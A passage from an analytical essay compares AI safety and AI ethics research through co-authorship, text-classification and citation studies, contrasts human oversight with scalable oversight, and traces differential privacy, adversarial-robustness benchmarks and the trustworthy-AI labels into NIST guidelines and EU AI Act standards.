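The study's other findings are weaker than they sound. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network. A few well-connected people hold most research networks together. A group of social science students mapped co-authorship among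 200 safety papers and found that researchers with several affiliations were less than 10% of the authors but held most of the central positions. That sample was small and hand-picked, and one reader estimated that adding the papers listed by various fellowship programmes would bring it to 400 or 500.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs who are within five steps of each other, where each step is a shared paper. This share was 23.6% for two safety authors, 16.9% for a safety author and an ethics author, and 15.0% for two ethics authors. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The share for mixed pairs would be 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, so the two groups are somewhat separated, but part of the pattern is that ethics researchers are loosely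 connected in general.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety met it, whereas the two studies' labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers. Silva classed most of the other safety papers as reliability and explainability or as general machine learning. Someone who makes image classifiers more robust could therefore count as a "safety researcher" in the co-authorship network without any contact with people who worry about human extinction.

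### Is silence the same as refusal?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed the text of papers rather than their authorship. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller had excluded preprints, although safety researchers often publish outside conferences. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

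| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers they could score as disengaged, and they define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the disagreements between the fields. But a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so the scores can't show whether the omission was deliberate. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. An engineer who writes about how a robot can explore a room without breaking things hasn't refused to discuss hiring discrimination by leaving it out. Most specialised papers in any subject would probably score the same way, and the study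 doesn't include another pair of fields for comparison.

The scale also counts some useful borrowing as disengagement. A paper that uses the other field's techniques "purely as methodology" gets a low integration score of 2. A safety paper that tests a model on a benchmark that ethics researchers built, and cites them without debating their views, would therefore count as disengaged. But this kind of reuse makes research cumulative. For example, HELM Safety includes the social-bias test BBQ, and OpenAI's alignment team tested InstructGPT for bias.

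The scores are somewhat uncertain too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their agreement with the language model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Their comparison of topics is more useful. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poor reproducibility, undisclosed training data and weak governance. They sometimes reach the same conclusion separately, as with concerns about construct validity. Some ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and some safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting the word "not".

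Papers that engage with the other field are mostly about values. About 30% of these bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method, such as reward modelling, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences a model should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with protecting models against attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers do.

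### Nobody has counted the citations

A citation study could show whether safety and ethics researchers who don't write papers together still read each other's work. Laufer and colleagues mapped citations within the FAccT conference, but not between ethics and safety. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that modern AI papers mainly cite mathematics and computer science, whereas early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art. If AI researchers cite few outsiders, safety researchers might rarely cite ethics work for reasons that have little to do with hostility between the two fields.

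Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal, and many citations are indeed perfunctory. As with the framework papers, the remedy is to read a sample of the citations, here from papers in both fields on a problem that both study. That would show more about accumulation than either of the large studies.

### Oversight, studied twice

Oversight would be a good problem for checking whether safety and ethics researchers build on each other's work, because Roytburg and Miller list "scalable oversight" as a safety keyword but "meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop" as ethics keywords.

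Research on human oversight is older than either label, and much of it comes from psychology, engineering and law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Students in a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Psychologists call this automation bias. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but their oversight won't help much if they approve whatever the system recommends.

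*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. In one example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, doctors use its results, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues would judge this arrangement by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They also warn that bad oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

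Safety researchers usually have a different situation in mind. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described scalable oversight as making good use of limited human supervision during training. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bowman and colleagues redefined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In one proposed method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner.

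| | Human oversight | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overseer | An expert, such as a radiologist | Someone who knows less than the model |
| Main origins | Aviation, nuclear power, law | AI safety |
| Typical methods | Training, warning systems, clear responsibilities | Debate, self-critique, weaker models as judges |
| Test of success | Less harm | More accurate judgments |

The difference in the first row justifies some separate research. A radiologist can catch an AI's mistake by looking at the scan, but not if the AI detects patterns that no radiologist can see. Still, the overseer in both cases is often a person who may trust a machine too much, and safety researchers were slow to study this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had studied automation bias widely in work on how people use computers, but rarely in scalable oversight.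 The paper appeared 26 years after the flight-simulation experiment and nine years after "Concrete Problems".

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, a technique based on psychological research from 1984. This helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

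Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. If so, the benefit would shrink as models become able to answer every question the participants can. This is a good example of cumulative research because it uses an old finding from one field to correct an optimistic result in another.

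Recchia and colleagues also share a source with Gaube and colleagues, a 2024 review of 106 experiments which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But hospitals so far have little to borrow from scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

### What each side says about the other

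In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced models. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from other researchers working on AI risks, who thought the letter neglected harms already happening. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the same pause as evidence that the safety and ethics communities agree.

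Ethics researchers mainly complain that speculation about catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Silva goes further, arguing that racism against Black people is itself a catastrophe and that safety researchers have defined the word to exclude it. Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The abstracts of 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% for ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

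Silva's definitions explain part of this contrast. The classifier put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem, so most papers likely to mention race couldn't count as safety papers. Silva acknowledges this and adds other measures, including how often safety papers mention race, but that measure also depends on which papers count as safety. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race is a better measure, and only three of them describe racial harm in terms of safety. Abstracts are also short, so they may leave out people whom a paper discusses in the main text.

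The same data give only limited support to the charge of distraction. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the period, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research, and paper counts don't measure political attention or funding. But only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most safety research at these conferences was about interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training.

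Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers make demands, such as "justice" or "inclusivity", that engineers can't turn into a model or a training method. This is true of some work but not of the fairness theorems, which are as exact as anything in alignment. Some ethical recommendations, such as proposals for labour laws, are also meant for governments or employers and don't need to be written as a loss function.

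### Should the two communities merge?

Roytburg and Miller want much closer integration, with joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. The best argument for this is that it would prevent duplicated work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate groups can rediscover each other's concepts without citing or learning from them. Separation can also hide side effects. Several papers in Silva's collection found that toxicity filters, or methods for making models less toxic, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers often want models to write less toxic text, but they could miss this harm if they searched only for safety papers, because these papers framed it as an ethics problem.

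The two groups also have good reasons to stay apart. Their aims differ, and an approach that suits one may be poor for the other. Interviews with people who were refused loans are good evidence about a lending system, but they won't show whether a model is deceptive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research, and recommend connecting the problems without necessarily merging the communities or their philosophies. Silva worries that people will read the findings as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". If safety is the larger and better-funded field, a merger on equal terms may be unlikely.

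Bristow and colleagues reject the idea that there are only two camps. They suggest that researchers test disputed claims where they can, and say so publicly when they agree with the other side. This would help with questions of fact, such as whether a toxicity filter blocks some dialects more than others, but it can't settle how much a small chance of extinction should count against a harm that is certain but affects fewer people.

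Working together on particular problems seems more promising than merging the two fields. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that tests both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats different groups fairly. This could reveal when improving one makes the other worse. But they also want such benchmarks to treat alignment as "a unified property", which would be a mistake if it led to a single score, because strong jailbreak resistance could offset unfairness. Reporting the two results separately would let each field use the benchmark without agreeing on what "alignment" means.

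## Which lines of work accumulated, and did the labels help them?

Most pillar frameworks include privacy and robustness, and each has a line of research that has clearly accumulated. Differential privacy limits what published results can reveal about any one person. Research on adversarial robustness tests whether image classifiers still work after someone deliberately alters the images. Specialists developed the main definitions and tests in both areas with little help from the umbrella labels. The labels more plausibly helped with funding, guidelines and law.

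### A budget for privacy

Suppose a hospital regularly publishes how many of its patients have kidney disease. If the number rises from 120 to 121 when Alice is the only new patient, anyone who knows she joined can work out her diagnosis. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) shows how much random noise the hospital would have to add to the number to prevent this.

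They required that, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, and for any published result,

probability of the result with one database ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with the other.

ε is the privacy loss. The noise depends on ε and on the query's sensitivity, which is the most one record can change the answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1, so the typical size of the noise is 1 ÷ ε. If ε is 0.1, the hospital might publish 113 or 128 instead of 120, and using Alice's real record instead of a different one makes any result at most about 11% more likely. People can still learn general facts from the data. If Alice smokes and the data show a link between smoking and heart disease, people may draw conclusions about her, but they could do that without her record.

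Someone could ask the same question 1,000 times and average out the noise, so the hospital also has to track its total privacy loss. Under the simplest composition rule, the losses add up. Ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 1, so a set of answers could be 2.7 times as likely with Alice's real record as with a different one. To keep the total at 0.1, the hospital would have to limit each answer's loss to 0.01. The typical noise would then be 100, almost as large as the count.

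This work built on a 2003 proof by Dinur and Nissim that someone who gets too many accurate answers about a database can reconstruct almost all of it. Later researchers improved the accounting of privacy loss. Under a 2016 version, ten answers need only about three times as much noise as one, instead of ten times, in return for a slightly weaker guarantee. Dwork and colleagues had called their condition "ε-indistinguishability". Renaming it "differential privacy" did little harm, because the inequality was visibly the same.

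### From theorem to census

The US Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for a product called OnTheMap. Google, Apple, Uber and Microsoft developed their own versions, and the Bureau then used it for the 2020 census, as Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. In the previous three censuses, the Bureau swapped some households' records. It couldn't publish the details without weakening the protection, so outsiders couldn't allow for the errors that swapping caused. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish every detail of the method except the random numbers.

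*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments of differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a newer use, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The training procedure, which dates from 2016, limits how much any one passage can change the model at each step and then adds noise. Google's team found no memorised passages in the model, whereas all the other Gemma models they tested had memorised some.

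Because of this protection, VaultGemma performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee, an ε of at most 2, applies to a single passage of 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), not to a person. If Alice's address appears in ten passages, the combined ε could reach 20, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Other people can disprove a false claim about ε. An auditor runs a program many times on two datasets, identical except that one has an extra record, and tries to tell from each output which dataset the program used. If ε is 1, an auditor who wrongly reports the record in 1% of the runs without it can correctly report it in at most 2.7% of the runs with it. A detection rate reliably above 2.7% would disprove the claim that ε is 1.

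In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) developed a less demanding check that looks inside the program and compares the sensitivity it assumes with the change that one record causes. If a program assumes a sensitivity of 1 and the true figure is 5, its real privacy loss is five times what it reports. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Widely used software had therefore been giving people weaker privacy than it claimed, but the exact definition made it possible to find and fix the errors.

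### The United States bans noise

The largest official user has since rejected the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion" in statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make the figures less detailed or, as a last resort, withhold some of them. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method. The 2020 results will not change, and the Bureau plans to release in mid-2027 a demonstration of its new approach for the 2030 census.

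The department's concern about accuracy is reasonable, because noise with a typical size of 10 hardly matters in a county of 50,000 people but could make the figure for a village of 20 useless. However, the alternatives may leave the village with no separate figure. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts told NPR the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to protect people while publishing useful local data.

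Withholding figures can also fail to protect people. Suppose a table gives a village's population as 40, including 25 working-age adults, but hides the numbers of children and pensioners. Anyone who knows there are 6 children can work out that there are 9 pensioners. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the agencies towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient after simulated attacks.

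Nobody had refuted the theorem, so the ban isn't an example of researchers retiring a failed method. Differential privacy lets officials calculate how much noise a given level of privacy requires, but they still have to decide whether the privacy is worth the loss of accuracy.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. In the most common test, an attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

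Nobody can try every permitted change, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and its designers' attack fools it on 300 of them, so they report a robust accuracy of 70%. If someone else's attack fools the model on 650, the true figure is at most 35%. The designers can't dispute this by choosing a different definition, because both attacks followed the same rules.

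Many early defences failed in this way. The usual attack calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's answer, then adjusts the pixels in the most harmful direction. Some defences disrupted this calculation, for example by adding randomness, but left the model vulnerable to harmful pixel changes. The usual attack failed, so the defence seemed to work until someone designed an attack that got around it.

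*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) responded to such errors with a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 models. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's internal calculations and some only its outputs. In a large earlier study, AutoAttack almost always measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. Because the set is fixed, people may be tempted to design defences that work only against those attacks, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular model.

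*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that most new papers on the subject were using AutoAttack by 2021. It also criticises the default setting as unrealistic, because even simple programs can detect the altered images. That is a good reason not to treat the RobustBench leaderboard as a measure of security in practice, but a weaker reason not to use it to compare classifiers, since an attacker who knew about the detector might also try to fool it.

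In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on attacks concerned jailbreaks of language models, for which such a test is harder to build. Researchers can list the permitted changes to a pixel, but there is no obvious limit on what someone may type into a chatbot. Less information is also public. For example, the published jailbreak results from the AILuminate benchmark don't name the systems.

### What the two lines share

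Both lines of research have a precise definition, a test that can refute a claim, and published failures that other researchers can learn from. Fairness research also had precise definitions, but inconsistent data preparation made many of its experiments hard to compare. Research on trustworthiness is further behind because it mostly lacks tests that can refute its claims.

The definition of differential privacy is older than the popular use of any of the labels, so it didn't come from them. RobustBench appeared a year after the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, so the labels could have influenced it. But Croce and colleagues say they created it because testing was unreliable, and they would have had that problem whatever the field was called.

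Precise definitions also cover much less than the pillars do. A company could train a model with differential privacy on medical records it had no right to use. RobustBench doesn't measure whether a classifier works on photographs from a different hospital. Researchers made progress partly by choosing a small piece of each problem, while frameworks are supposed to cover all of it.

There is better evidence that the labels helped practitioners use differential privacy. In 2023, NIST responded to President Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI by drafting guidelines for evaluating the technique. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out 15 months after the draft. NIST considered the technology relatively mature but worried that, without standards, a vendor might promise that nobody could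 ever be re-identified.

Nanayakkara and colleagues then used the draft guidelines to design a standard way to describe deployments in a public registry. They also borrowed from model cards, a format that came out of research on fairness and accountability. They filled in 21 entries and interviewed 16 practitioners, who liked the registry but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. This is a documented case of a label leading to a tool that other people reused, though a government order with a different title could have requested the same guidelines.

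### From guidelines to law

The best argument for the labels is that they helped researchers get funding and places to publish. A broad label can help a funder explain what its money is for, and DARPA's programme on explainable AI and the British one on responsible AI both paid for research under a label. FAccT gave researchers a place to publish such work. A label can also help a researcher's career, which is partly why some natural language processing researchers adopted the word "mechanistic".

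The largest institutional effect may be on law. The EU's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's preamble cites the guidelines and lists their seven principles. Its duties for high-risk systems include data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, all of which appear in the guidelines. The guidelines also include environmental well-being, but the Act did not make it one of these duties.

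The AI Act's method of enforcement comes instead from existing EU product law, which let companies show that machinery or toys were safe by following technical standards. Under the Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, as the Joint Research Centre explains. So the guidelines probably influenced what the Act covers more than how it works.

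The label also appears in the work of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee writing the standards. A presentation from the Council of the EU (2025) lists an "AI trustworthiness framework" among the committee's standards, along with standards for risk management, quality management and cybersecurity. Hallensleben (2025), in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, credits a diagram to the EU's expert group. Hallensleben chaired the committee, so its leadership at least knew the group's work, but one diagram is weak evidence that the group's guidelines shaped the standards.

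### Was the research ready for standards?

The standards were late. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up their procedures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expected the first standards in 2026, followed by a review before companies could rely on them.

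The EU then postponed the duties themselves. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

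Unfinished research explains only part of this. A post in Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the late standards to their complexity, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for a very large and diverse committee to agree. It adds that existing international standards work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. NIST finished its privacy guidelines much faster, but they were voluntary and had four authors, so the comparison does not fairly test which research was more mature.

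Still, the research helped standards writers much more on some subjects than on others. They could specify which changes to an image are permitted and which attacks to use when testing a classifier's robustness, but for explanations they would have to choose among dozens of metrics that often conflict. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC was about to open its quality management standard to public comment. A company can meet much of such a standard by assigning responsibilities and keeping records, without settling what makes an explanation faithful.

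### Created, redirected or relabelled?

A label could be associated with more research for three different reasons, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The label created research | Researchers do more work in total, and the new work depends on the label's funding or venues |
| The label redirected research | The same researchers move to the new subject and do less of something else |
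| People attached the label afterwards | Titles and keywords change, but methods, datasets and references stay the same |

Funders could distinguish these explanations using their own records. Suppose a funder ranks applications for a call on responsible AI, then compares the 50 applicants just above the cut-off with the 50 just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the money. Over the next five years, the funded group publishes 150 papers on the subject and the unfunded group publishes 90. If the funded group also published 60 fewer papers on other subjects than the unfunded group, the call redirected their work, but if both groups published the same number on other subjects, the call created new research. Someone would also need to read the papers, in case the extra 60 used the same methods and datasets as before under a new name.

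This comparison would measure the effect of the funding and the label together. To isolate the label's effect, researchers could study a programme that changed its name but kept its budget, staff and selection rules. The renamed British and American safety institutes are poor examples because their governments changed some of their tasks at the same time.

The available cases support different explanations. Differential privacy was already an established subject when trustworthy AI frameworks listed privacy as a pillar, so the label came afterwards. NIST's guidelines look more like redirection, since they applied existing expertise to a new task. The British programme on responsible AI could fit any of the three explanations. The work on European standards is the clearest case for creation, because the committee took it on to support the AI Act, though a law with the same duties and a different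 name would also have needed those standards.
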